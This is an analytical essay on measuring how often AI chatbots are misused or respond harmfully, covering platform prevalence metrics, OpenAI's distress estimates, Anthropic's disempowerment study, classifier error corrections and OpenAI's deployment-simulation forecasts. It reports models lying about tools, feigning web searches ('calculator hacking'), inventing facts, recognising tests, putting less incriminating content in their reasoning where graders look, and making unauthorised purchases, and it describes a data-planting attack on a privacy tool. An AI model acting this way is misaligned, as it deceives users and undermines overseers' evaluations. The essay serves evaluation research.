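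Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested Clio's design in *CLIOPATRA*, using a copy they ran themselves. They mixed artificial medical conversations with a thousand real ones from WildChat and asked whether an attacker who could add conversations to the data might learn a person's illness from the published descriptions. The attacker knew the person's age, gender and one symptom. When one family of open models ran the tool, the attacker identified the illness in 65% of cases and was almost always right when giving an answer. With Claude models, the attack succeeded in 17% of cases. When Claude models ran the tool on 100,000 conversations, the figure was 2%, even though the attacker knew five symptoms.

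Anthropic acknowledged the general risk when Annamalai and colleagues reported it, and told them about several defences it was exploring. For the 2026 pilot, it commissioned an audit from the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London. The auditors had two weeks with the results Anthropic planned to publish. They could not identify any user, but they linked one group to a popular open-source project because the description repeated some of the project's distinctive wording.

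Annamalai and colleagues object that the audit does not rule out their attack. They have a point, since the auditors worked from finished results and could not plant conversations beforehand. Anthropic considers such planting impractical, because an outsider would not know the research question or the dates of the sample, and the planted conversations would have to be randomly selected from a very large volume of traffic. It separately considers a malicious researcher, who can't see conversations or run the tool. But a researcher, or a friend of one, would know the question in advance and could plant conversations as any user could.

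The risk to any one user still looks small, because the 2% comes from an experiment in which the tool analysed every conversation. In the pilot, the victim's conversation would first have to be among the 250,000 selected. Neither the experiment nor the audit gives a probability for the real system, though, and even a small risk per person could expose somebody if Anthropic runs many more studies.

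Anthropic will respond to the auditors' finding mainly by substantially raising the minimum number of users per group. That will make the descriptions safer to publish, but it will also hide more of the rare uses. Annamalai and colleagues want formal privacy protections, which some other systems already have. The best-known kind, differential privacy, guarantees that the published results would be almost the same with or without any one person's data, so one person's request for help with a nerve agent could not noticeably change them.

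## Estimates of how common harmful conversations are

A provider can estimate how common a kind of conversation is by labelling a random sample of conversations by one definition and reporting the share that fits. Social media companies published such estimates years before ChatGPT existed. Their counts of deleted posts had the same weakness as AI providers' counts of banned accounts, because both rise when detection improves.

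### What people see on Facebook and YouTube

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, defines prevalence as the share of all content views that are of rule-breaking content. It estimates this share from a sample of views that its reviewers label. Meta counts views because a post that nobody sees does little damage. Facebook's *Hard Questions* (2018) gives the example that a piece of hate speech seen a million times in ten minutes is far worse than one seen ten times in half an hour.

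YouTube's version is the violative view rate, the percentage of views that are of videos that break its rules. *Building greater transparency and accountability with the Violative View Rate* put the rate at 0.16–0.18% for the last quarter of 2020, or 16 to 18 of every 10,000 views. That was over 70% lower than in the same quarter of 2017. The rate excludes spam, according to Google's *Transparency Report*.

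Unlike a count of removals, a random sample includes violations that nobody caught. Facebook (2021) reported that it had found over 97% of the hate speech it acted on before any user reported it, but conceded that this "proactive rate" doesn't show what the company is missing. If a platform removes 100 posts and its software found 97 of them first, the rate is 97% whether the platform missed ten other posts or ten thousand.

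Measured prevalence still depends on the rules and on the people who apply them. In late 2025 the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Instagram appeared to rise from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.09–0.11%. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes this to better training and workflows for the reviewers who label the samples, so what people saw may not have changed. YouTube's rate rose slightly in 2025 because the company had tightened its gambling policy, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*. Google hired an outside academic, Barnett, to assess its method. In *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology* (2021), he called it "thoroughly sensible". He worked from company documents, interviews and summary data, so his approval applies more to the statistics than to the reviewers' individual decisions.

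Meta's metric would need changes to suit a chatbot. It excludes private messages on Messenger and Instagram, but nearly all chatbot conversations are private. The number of views is also a poor measure of the harm done by text that someone copies and sends elsewhere, such as the Cambodian scammers' fake group chat.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published estimates that resemble these metrics, but neither measures misuse. OpenAI's estimate covers users in distress, while Anthropic's covers conversations that may undermine people's own judgement and deliberately excludes users who show malicious intent. Anthropic's estimate of its revenue from rule-breaking customers doesn't show how common misuse is either, since one large reseller could account for more of that revenue than thousands of scammers.

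### OpenAI's rates per user and per message

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) gives estimates for three kinds of distress. The last column multiplies the rates by 800 million weekly users, as The Decoder did at the time.

| Kind of distress | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
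| Signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

One person can show several of these signs, so the figures in the last column cannot be added to get a total of about three million people.

OpenAI warned that its estimates could change materially as its methods and users changed. Ten months later, NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) still applied the 0.15% estimate for suicide to 900 million users, which gives 1.35 million people a week. The increase of 150,000 over the October estimate comes entirely from ChatGPT's growth, because the calculation assumes that the rate had not changed. Nobody outside OpenAI can check that assumption.

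The share of users is larger than the share of messages because a single conversation is enough to count someone for the whole week, while most of that person's messages may be about other things. If k is the average number of messages that a user sends in a week, and f is the average number of qualifying messages from each user who counts, then:

share of messages = share of users × f / k

Chatterji and colleagues report 18 billion messages a week from 700 million users in July 2025, so k, the average number of messages per user per week, is about 26. With OpenAI's rates, f, the average number of flagged messages per flagged user per week, is then roughly 4 for psychosis or mania, 5 for emotional attachment and 9 for suicide. Rounding in OpenAI's rates alone means that the figure for psychosis or mania could be anywhere from 2 to 6. The figure for suicide is probably too high, because OpenAI's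 user rate covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while its message rate also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

The expected-harm formula uses the message rate because q(c) is a share of interactions, while someone planning a crisis service needs the number of people. At the July 2025 volume, 0.05% is 9 million messages a week, and ChatGPT could answer each one well or badly.

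A rate per user also depends heavily on the length of the period. OpenAI's figure of 0.15% of users showing signs of suicidal planning is weekly. The yearly rate would also be 0.15% if these were the same people every week, but about 7.8% if they were different people every week. The weekly figure is consistent with anything in between, so it can't be compared with a yearly rate from a health survey. Definitions matter just as much. *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) cites a panel of people aged 13 to 21 in which 13.1% had consulted generative AI for mental-health advice, a category that includes a lot of ordinary stress.

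None of these rates shows that ChatGPT makes people ill. They are estimates of exposure, and with hundreds of millions of users, many would be in distress whatever the model was like. (Emotional attachment is a partial exception, since a warmer or more flattering model might well produce more of it.)

### How often ChatGPT answered as intended

OpenAI separately measured how its models tend to respond. It gave the new version of GPT-5 and the August 2025 version the same sets of difficult conversations, more than 1,000 for each kind of distress, and an automated grader compared the answers with OpenAI's guidelines. OpenAI also estimated how much less often answers fell short of the guidelines in real use with the new version.

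| Kind of distress | August version met the guidelines | October version met the guidelines | Fall in failures on the test | Fall in failures in real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 27% | 92% | 89% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% | 94% | About 80% |

Both versions faced the same situations on the test, so a change in ChatGPT's users cannot explain the improvement. The model's disposition changed, at least according to OpenAI's grader. The falls in real use are harder to attribute because OpenAI introduced other safeguards at about the same time, including one that sends sensitive conversations to safer models. OpenAI credits the 65% fall in the suicide category to these safeguards as well as to the improved model, so that figure describes the whole product rather than the model alone.

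OpenAI's figures don't show how many bad answers ChatGPT gives a week. Multiplying the 9 million messages a week by the new model's 9% failure rate for suicide gives about 800,000, but that rate comes from test conversations OpenAI chose because they were likely to draw out bad answers. OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. For real use, it estimates that failures fell by 65% but doesn't give the starting rate. A fall from 10% to 3.5% would leave about 315,000 failures a week, while a fall from 1% to 0.35% would leave about 31,500. OpenAI could resolve this by publishing the rate before or after the fall.

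A failure here is also any answer that doesn't fully comply with the guidelines, a much wider category than answers that hurt someone. Clinicians who reviewed over 1,800 responses found 39% to 52% fewer undesired answers from the new model than from the older GPT-4o. But they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so a 9% failure rate could change a good deal if different clinicians set the standard.

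OpenAI has since reported that its newer models followed its safety policies in roughly 99% of responses in long simulated conversations about self-harm, up from 86% for an earlier model, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*. This is new evidence about how the models tend to behave in a difficult kind of situation, but it doesn't update the 0.15% figure, which could have doubled or halved since.

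### Disempowerment in 1.5 million Claude conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied a less obvious danger, that people might let Claude distort their beliefs, moral judgements or decisions. They took 1,499,397 random conversations from Claude.ai's consumer service, dated 12 to 19 December 2025. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, discarded those with no apparent relevance, such as purely technical work, and kept 110,233 (7.35%). Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, then rated each remaining conversation on a scale from none to severe. The rates below come from Anthropic's summary of the study.

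| Type of potential | What a severe case looks like | Severe | Moderate | Mild |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | Claude confirms a delusion or invents information | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 60 |
| Value judgement distortion | The user systematically leaves moral judgements to Claude | 1 in 2,100 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 70 |
| Action distortion | The user hands over many decisions across areas of life | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 47 |

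"Potential" means that a conversation could lead someone to false beliefs, or to judgements and actions at odds with their own values. Sharma and colleagues could not observe what people really valued or what they did afterwards, so a severe rating does not mean that anyone came to harm. They looked separately for signs of actual harm, such as a user regretting a message that Claude had drafted and they had sent. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%. They regard these rates as minimums, since few people would return to tell Claude about their regrets.

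Each rate in the table combines exposure with disposition, but the mix differs by row. A conversation is rated as reality distortion only if the user presents a delusion and Claude confirms it. If Claude corrects the user, the rating is "none". The rate of 1 in 1,300 is therefore close to q × p in the expected-harm formula. For action distortion, a severe rating depends mainly on how much the user hands over to Claude, so the rate is weaker evidence about Claude.

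This is also why the severe rate for reality distortion, 0.076%, should not be compared with OpenAI's 0.07% for psychosis and mania, although the numbers nearly match. OpenAI counted users who showed possible signs of these conditions in a given week, regardless of how ChatGPT replied. Sharma and colleagues counted conversations in which Claude made things worse or may have done so.

The overall rate depends heavily on the mix of topics. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some type, compared with under 1% of those about software development. Software development made up about 40% of the traffic. If five percentage points of Claude's traffic moved from software to relationships, the overall rate would rise by 0.35 to 0.4 percentage points, even if Claude answered the same way as before.

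Sharma and colleagues also found that moderate and severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. They used over 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate, because Anthropic keeps those for longer. The rise also appeared within the riskiest topics, so a change in topics can't explain all of it. The newer models may have behaved worse, since the rise was steepest around the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. But the rise was also gradual, and people may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started leaving ratings. Sharma and colleagues are right, on this evidence, not to attribute the rise to any model.

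### How well the classifiers worked

To validate the ratings, a person labelled 50 conversations on seven scales: the three in the table and four for related factors such as the user's vulnerability. Claude Opus 4.5 matched 74.29% of the person's 350 ratings exactly and came within one level on 96.29%. In a separate check on 5,000 conversations, the first filter wrongly discarded about 12% of those that the full classifiers rated moderate or severe on any scale.

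This is reasonable evidence that Claude understood the scales, but it doesn't establish a rate as low as 0.076%. That rate corresponds to about 1,140 conversations. If Claude had wrongly rated just 0.5% of the 110,233 screened conversations as severe, about 550 of those cases, nearly half, would be false. A check on 50 conversations, chosen to include plenty of severe ones, is far too small to rule out an error rate of 0.5%. Random sampling error is only about 0.004 percentage points either way. Sharma and colleagues caution against treating their results as high-precision estimates.

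The general problem is that the conversations a classifier flags include harmless ones. If the true rate is t, then:

flagged rate = t × sensitivity + (1 − t) × (1 − specificity)

Sensitivity is the detection rate, and specificity is one minus the false-positive rate. Solving for t gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which epidemiologists use when a medical test is imperfect:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

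Suppose that 1,000 in a million conversations are harmful, a true rate of 0.1%, and that a classifier detects 90% of them.

| | False-positive rate of 0.1% | False-positive rate of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful conversations flagged | 900 | 900 |
| Harmless conversations flagged | 999 | 4,995 |
| Flagged rate | 0.19% | 0.59% |
| Share of flags that are correct | 47% | 15% |

The correction turns both 0.19% and 0.59% back into 0.1% if the error rates are right, but it can make the estimate worse if they are wrong. An analyst who believed that the false-positive rate was 0.1% when it was really 0.5% would estimate the true rate at 0.54%, more than five times its actual value. The opposite mistake would give −0.35%, which is obviously wrong. Mistakes about the detection rate matter much less when cases are this rare. If the classifier caught 70% of harmful conversations instead of 90%, the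 flagged rate in the first column would drop only from 0.19% to 0.17%.

OpenAI acknowledges this difficulty in a footnote, comparing its task to testing for a rare disease. But it published neither error rate with its estimates and doesn't state whether it corrected the estimates for these errors. If the 0.15% for suicide were an uncorrected flagged rate and the detection rate were 90%, the true rate would be about 0.06% with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and zero with a false-positive rate of 0.15%. The true rate is surely above zero, but a reader can't tell from the published figures whether 1.2 million people a week is about right or double the true number.

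False positives also raise per-user rates more than per-message rates. If each user sends 26 messages a week, a classifier that checks each message separately and wrongly flags 0.01% of harmless ones will wrongly flag about 0.26% of harmless users every week, which is more than 0.15%.

### Missed cases and samples with none

Providers could measure their classifiers' errors by having people label some of the conversations, but when harmful cases are rare, people would spend most of their time labelling harmless ones. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) describes a way to reduce this work on a platform where users view content. The system samples risky or widely seen content more often and has a language model label it. To keep the estimate unbiased, an item ten times as likely to be drawn counts one-tenth as much.

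A chatbot provider could do the same by checking many flagged conversations and fewer unflagged ones. In the first column of the example, reviewers who checked all 1,899 flagged conversations would find 900 harmful ones. The other 100 harmful conversations are among some 998,000 unflagged ones, a rate of about one in 10,000. A random sample of 10,000 unflagged conversations would contain one harmful conversation on average, and more than a third of such samples would contain none.

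Reviewers who find no cases in n independent draws can still put an upper limit of about 3/n on the true rate p, as with failed attacks on a model, because the chance of finding none, (1 − p)^n, falls to 5% when p is about that high. So if they found nothing in 10,000 unflagged conversations, they could be 95% confident that the rate among all unflagged conversations was below 0.03%. That allows for about 300 missed cases, so the classifier's detection rate could be as low as 75%.

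Meta publishes upper limits when violations are too rare to estimate precisely. Its example is a limit of 0.04% of views for terrorist propaganda, which is what a simple random sample of 7,500 views would support if none contained any. On a large service, such a limit may not be very reassuring. If reviewers checked a million random ChatGPT messages and found no request for help with a dangerous pathogen, the limit would be three in a million. At ChatGPT's June 2025 volume, there could still be nearly 8,000 such requests a day.

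The limit also assumes that reviewers would recognise every case. If they recognise only a share s of cases, the limit becomes 3/(n × s), which is twice as high when they miss half. Nobody has a good estimate of s for deliberate misuse.

### Why concealed misuse is harder to count

People in distress often describe it plainly to a chatbot. NPR reports that Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American who died by suicide in February 2025, had confided in ChatGPT for months about struggles whose depth she hid from her parents, her best friend and her therapist. Some users only imply their distress, and some present their own experiences as fiction. But the evidence is mostly in the conversation, and clinicians can read a sample and roughly agree on what they see.

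Evidence of misuse is often outside the conversation. A human reviewer who read full transcripts from the Chinese studio's dating apps would probably have labelled them harmless, because the transcripts did not show the deception. When reviewers and the classifier make the same mistake, comparing their labels makes the classifier look more accurate than it is.

Sampling individual conversations cannot detect a harmful job that is split across many of them. If somebody builds a piece of malware through twenty requests in twenty separate conversations, and each request has a legitimate use, a sample of any size will contain no harmful conversations. Anthropic acknowledges, in writing about disempowerment, that its safeguards work mainly on individual exchanges and may miss patterns that develop over time. Malicious users can create such patterns on purpose. Sampling whole accounts would help,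 except against people who use several accounts or several companies' models.

Many requests that serve misuse are also identical to harmless ones. If a scammer and a shopkeeper ask for the same translation, a classifier that reads only the request will flag scammers as often as shopkeepers. Its sensitivity then equals its false-positive rate, so the denominator of the Rogan–Gladen correction, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is zero. The correction fails because the flagged rate would be the same whether one translation in a million served a scam or one in ten did. A larger sample wouldn't solve this problem, but information about the account might.

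Providers can't fix this by testing a classifier on known misuse, since they know about it largely because they detected it. They could instead have testers pose as misusers and count how many the system catches. Common Sense Media, a non-profit, ran a similar test for distress. It set up more than a dozen accounts on ChatGPT for Teens, which is supposed to alert parents to conversations about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, and found that alerts often came late or never, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). OpenAI objected that much of the testing may have ended before the parental controls were fully active. Common Sense Media answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough, and that only accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations triggered notifications. The dispute shows that planted accounts need to resemble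 real ones closely. That is harder with misusers than with distressed teenagers, because testers can copy only the methods of misuse they know.

A provider could still estimate the prevalence of overt misuse, meaning requests whose wording alone shows that they break its rules, such as an explicit request for ransomware. If it sampled conversations at random and published its classifier's error rates, the estimate would be a useful minimum for all misuse. But a fall in that minimum could mean either that fewer people wanted ransomware or that more of them had learned not to ask for it by name.

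## Running a new model on the same real conversations

A provider can separate changes in its model from changes in its users by having a new model answer the same messages that people sent in real conversations with an old model, then comparing the two models' answers. If the new model gives harmful answers less often, a change in users can't be the reason.

OpenAI calls its version of this design "deployment simulation". *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, June 2026) presents it as a way to forecast how often a model will misbehave after release, and Williams and colleagues report the full study. They tracked 20 kinds of undesired behaviour, which cover more than misuse. Nine are mostly failures of honesty or diligence, such as making up facts. The other eleven are kinds of harmful content, including help with violent or illegal acts.

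### How the replay works

The method has five steps. Y stands for the model already in use and X for the candidate that may replace it.

1. Draw a random sample of users' messages from recent conversations with Y, after software has removed identifying details. Keep each conversation up to the chosen message and delete everything after it, including Y's reply.
2. Have X write the next reply.
3. Use an automated auditor to search X's replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
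4. Have a grading model label each reply for each tracked behaviour, using fixed instructions. The share of replies that get a label is the forecast for that behaviour.
5. After X's release, run the same graders on real conversations with X and compare the results with the forecast.

Williams and colleagues write r_c(X→Y) for the rate of behaviour c when model X answers conversations users had with model Y, and r_c(X) for the rate after X's release. In the expected-harm formula's terms, r_c(X→Y) combines Y's exposure with X's disposition, so a rate of 16 harmful replies per 100,000 could come from 16 requests that X always answers harmfully, or 1,600 that it answers harmfully 1% of the time. But when both models answer the same conversations, the difference between r_c(X→Y) and r_c(Y→Y) comes from their dispositions.

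Help with violent wrongdoing, for example, fell from 26.2 per 100,000 replies with GPT-5.2 to 15.9 with GPT-5.4 in the simulation, and from 24.9 to 15.9 in real use. Because the two falls are so similar, a change in what people asked for probably explains little of the fall in real use. Neither a threat report nor a count of banned accounts could support that conclusion.

### How good the forecasts were

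The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. About 700,000 of them came from two weeks in March 2026, shortly after the release of GPT-5.4, and the study used these to check its forecasts for that model. The table gives the rates of six of the 20 behaviours, in cases per 100,000 replies.

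| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real use | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Help with non-violent wrongdoing | 13.3 | 12.0 | 11.4 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Made-up facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

OpenAI emphasises how often the forecasts got the direction of change right. Over three releases, the real rate of some forbidden content rose or fell at least 1.5-fold in 13 cases, and the forecasts had the direction right in 12 of them, or 92%. With all 20 behaviours included, the figure was 84%.

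For comparison, OpenAI's "challenging prompts" had the direction right in 7 of the 13 cases, or 54%. These prompts are real messages that had led earlier models to misbehave, although The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* describes them as standard tests, which might suggest made-up questions. The study did not compare its forecasts with hand-written tests. Three of the six misses concerned extremism, where every model had passed every prompt, so the prompts gave no direction. It is fair to count these against the prompts, because a test that can't register a change is a poor test. Without them, though, the gap is narrow, with the simulation right in 9 of 10 cases and the prompts in 7.

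The 92% also depends on knowing which real rates changed, but a developer deciding whether to release a model can see only which forecast rates changed. Based on the published rates for forbidden content, which are rounded, the simulated rate changed at least 1.5-fold in 12 cases. The real rate moved in the same direction in 10 of them, so the forecasts still provide a useful warning.

Williams and colleagues predicted that the simulation would do better than simply assuming that the new model would misbehave exactly as often as the last one. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was no better. Among the 11 behaviours whose real rate changed at least 1.5-fold, the simulation was closer for eight. However, a forecast of no change is always wrong by at least 1.5-fold in such cases, so this comparison favours the simulation. Among the other nine behaviours,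 the simulation was closer for three.

OpenAI gives the median error as 1.5-fold, so a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would typically lead to a forecast of about 7 or 15. But the published rates imply that assuming no change would also have given a median error of about 1.5-fold for GPT-5.4. The high correlation between forecast and real rates (0.91 on a logarithmic scale) is not decisive either. Made-up facts are nearly a hundred times as common as unsafe help with self-harm, and any forecast that gives common behaviours higher rates than rare ones will correlate well with the real rates. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for assuming no change.

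The simulation is more useful when a model changes a lot. The rate of lying about tools more than tripled between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and the simulation's forecast was within 5% of the new rate, while assuming no change would have missed the increase.

OpenAI describes the GPT-5.4 forecasts as registered in advance. The researchers registered the published forecasts on 20 April 2026, after the model's release but the day before they first looked at the real rates. They had registered an earlier set on 6 March, before the release, and then improved the simulation. They later found two mistakes in the figures used for comparison, and correcting them weakened the results. The simulation's advantage over the challenging prompts is now only just statistically significant (p = 0.047), and Williams and colleagues say that nobody should treat it as confirmatory. In the set registered before the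 release, the advantage was not significant (p = 0.13). To their credit, they report all these versions in the paper.

### Where the errors came from

The largest forecasting error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search. This behavior first appeared in GPT-5.1. GPT-5.4 did it about 21 times as often as forecast.

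To find out why forecasts go wrong, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 answer its own past conversations again. A perfect replay would match real use, so any gap must come from differences between the replay and the real product, such as tools that behave differently. Comparing these replies with GPT-5.4's replies to GPT-5.2's users isolates the effect of the change in conversations, because the model and the replay method are the same in both.

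Most of the largest errors came from the replay. Williams and colleagues estimate that, with a perfect replay, the largest remaining error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5-fold. This is encouraging, because engineers can improve a replay but can't control what users will ask. It is also a rare direct measurement of how much exposure matters. With the same model, switching from one release's conversations to the next's could change a rate by up to about 2.5-fold. The users of two rival companies probably differ much more than the users of two releases of one product a few months apart.

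For the typical behaviour, the real rate also varied more from week to week under a single model than from one model to the next. Users could have caused this variation, but so could OpenAI, which adjusts ChatGPT's instructions between releases. A provider that compared one week of the old model with one week of the new could easily mistake ordinary variation for an effect of the release.

The search for new kinds of misbehaviour has been tested less. Williams and colleagues report that the automated auditor would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, but they established this afterwards, and for only one fairly common behaviour. The auditor found nothing new in GPT-5.4's replies to real conversations. The researchers take this as evidence that no new type of misbehaviour occurred in more than about one in 35,000 replies, assuming the auditor detects anything that happens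 at least ten times in the sample.

### Whether models recognise the replay as a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users. To check whether replayed conversations are recognisable as tests, the researchers had GPT-5.2 read finished conversations and judge whether each was real or a test. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with between 98.9% and 100% for traditional tests, which included exam questions and coding benchmarks.

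The traditional tests had obvious signs that they were tests, such as exam-style wording or a request for a file called "solution.py". The real conversations that GPT-5.2 mistook for tests mostly involved people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. Under the forum version of the paper by Williams and colleagues, one person replied that tool errors and unexpectedly edited files can also make a model mention being tested, in real use as well as in the replay.

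Judging a finished conversation from outside is different from becoming suspicious during one, so the researchers also searched the models' written reasoning for signs of suspicion. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned possible oversight or grading in 0.12% of real conversations and in 62% to 76% of tests designed to provoke misconduct. Replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of real ones on every measure. This similarity is probably the method's clearest advantage. It doesn't depend on accurate forecasts, and it will be hard to match with hand-written tests.

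### Standardised rates and the two invented providers

The same design can compare models from different companies by their standardised rates, which apply one common mix of situations to every model:

standardised rate = Σ_c w(c) × p(c)

Here w(c) is the share of situations of kind c in the common mix. Epidemiologists use the same calculation to compare death rates in countries with older and younger populations. They apply each country's death rate at each age to one standard population.

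Provider A, one of the two invented companies, recorded far more harm than Provider B, although its model was only a quarter as likely to respond harmfully to a harmful request. When both models are given the same 50,000 harmful requests, Provider B's model produces more harmful responses.

| | Provider A | Provider B |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded cases | 2,500 | 200 |
| Harmful responses to its own users | 5,000 | 2,000 |
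| Harmful responses to the common 50,000 requests | 2,500 | 10,000 |

The number 2,500 appears twice for A by coincidence. The last row doesn't account for how many customers each company has or how well it catches those who misuse its models.

The result depends on the mix of requests, though. Suppose 90% of the common requests are for fraud and 10% are for malware, and the models have different weaknesses.

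| | Provider A | Provider B |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud requests answered harmfully | 2% | 22% |
| Malware requests answered harmfully | 32% | 2% |
| Standardised rate, 90% fraud and 10% malware | 5% | 20% |
| Standardised rate, 20% fraud and 80% malware | 26% | 6% |

The first mix gives the same 5% and 20% as before. The second makes A's model look more than four times worse than B's, and the ranking changes when malware reaches 40% of the requests. Neither mix is the correct one, because a bank worried about scams would care about the first and a hospital worried about ransomware would care about the second. If one model were safer for every kind of request, no mix could reverse the ranking, so a provider that publishes its rates for each kind lets readers check whether the choice of mix matters.

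On the same conversations, GPT-5.4 gave less help with violent wrongdoing than GPT-5.2 but produced more hateful content, with 25.1 cases per 100,000 replies compared with 14.3 for GPT-5.2. Whether the newer model is safer depends on how much weight each behaviour gets, which is partly a judgement about severity.

### Replaying public conversations

A company can't hand its users' private conversations to a rival or an outside auditor, so a comparison between companies needs a public set of conversations. Williams and colleagues tested WildChat, a collection of chats from 2023 and 2024 whose users agreed to have them published. They had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write the final reply in 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the resulting rates with those in real ChatGPT use.

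The average error using WildChat conversations was 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold using recent private conversations. OpenAI's page gives the same two figures. These are averages, so they are not directly comparable with the median of 1.5. The WildChat version correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is better than one might expect from conversations at least two years old, but it is a weak basis for choosing between two similar models.

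In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the analysis to five OpenAI models. Their WildChat forecasts fell within a factor of about 11 of the real rate 95% of the time, so a forecast of 10 cases per 100,000 would be compatible with a real rate of anywhere from about 1 to 110. Errors were about 37 times larger for six behaviours connected with tool use or long tasks, which people rarely asked of a chatbot in 2023. Both the forecast and the real rates include the effects of OpenAI's safeguards, so they describe the product rather than the model alone.

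Outsiders also usually can't see a model's private reasoning, where some dishonesty is easiest to spot. In the main study, when the graders couldn't see it, the average error for the honesty-related behaviours rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, though that difference could be due to chance.

Sheahan and Carroll also came close to calculating a standardised rate across companies. They sent the same 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 judge whether each reply contained anything misaligned. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic testing tool that generates high-stakes scenarios. The WildChat and Petri rankings put 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order.

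The two rankings agree strikingly, but it is unclear why. The WildChat conversations might reveal a general tendency that also affects how models behave in dangerous situations. Sheahan and Carroll suggest, more cautiously, that both rankings mostly reflect ordinary failings such as making things up. Their reading seems more likely, since about two-thirds of the conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting, which reveals little about how a model handles a request for ransomware.

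The judge is an OpenAI model, so it may favour other OpenAI models, which learned similar rules. Sheahan and Carroll admit this. They repeated the comparison with OpenAI's o3 as the judge and got almost the same order, but a judge from one of the other three companies would have been a better check.

### Replays for coding agents

Replaying a conversation is harder when the model can take actions. A programming agent may edit files, run commands and contact other computers hundreds of times in one task. Letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the damage that the test is supposed to predict.

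OpenAI's solution is to have a second model simulate the tools. When the agent runs a command, the second model generates a plausible result. Williams and colleagues gave this model the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past commands and their results, and read-only access to some services. They showed a judging model pairs of sessions, one real and one simulated. The judge mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulating model had none of these resources, and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, which is about what guessing would produce.

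OpenAI has used this version on its own employees' work before recent releases. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 was slightly more misaligned than GPT-5.4 on the same tasks, though nearly all of the misbehaviour was minor. It also forecasts that about 0.056% of replies in ordinary ChatGPT conversations might break the harassment policy. OpenAI expects a lower rate in the real product because the forecast covers only the model itself. It calls the method "still experimental".

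OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks to test GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports about 53% fewer flags for more serious misbehaviour than with GPT-5.6 Sol on matched tasks. A change in detection might explain some of the fall, because the graders judged misbehaviour from the models' written reasoning, where the system card says Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information. Other tests suggest that much of the improvement is real. In simulated office work under the default instructions, for example, 3.0% of Astra's runs had a misaligned outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase, against 8.0% of Sol's. OpenAI also warns that results from its own employees' work don't directly measure safety among outside customers.

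### What the replays leave out

For anyone interested in misuse, the most serious gap in this method is that it can miss rare behaviour. OpenAI says its experiments can't be expected to measure anything that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. At ChatGPT's volume in June 2025, a behaviour at that rate would occur about 13,000 times a day.

The threshold applies to exposure multiplied by disposition, so it can miss a very bad disposition when the relevant requests are rare. If one message in a million asks for help with a dangerous pathogen, a random sample of 200,000 messages would contain no such request about 82% of the time. In those cases, the forecast would be the same whether the model always helped with such requests or never did.

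Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting for the oversampling, as some platforms do when they estimate prevalence. This would help with pathogen requests that users have already made, but not with requests they never made because the old model wasn't capable enough to be worth asking.

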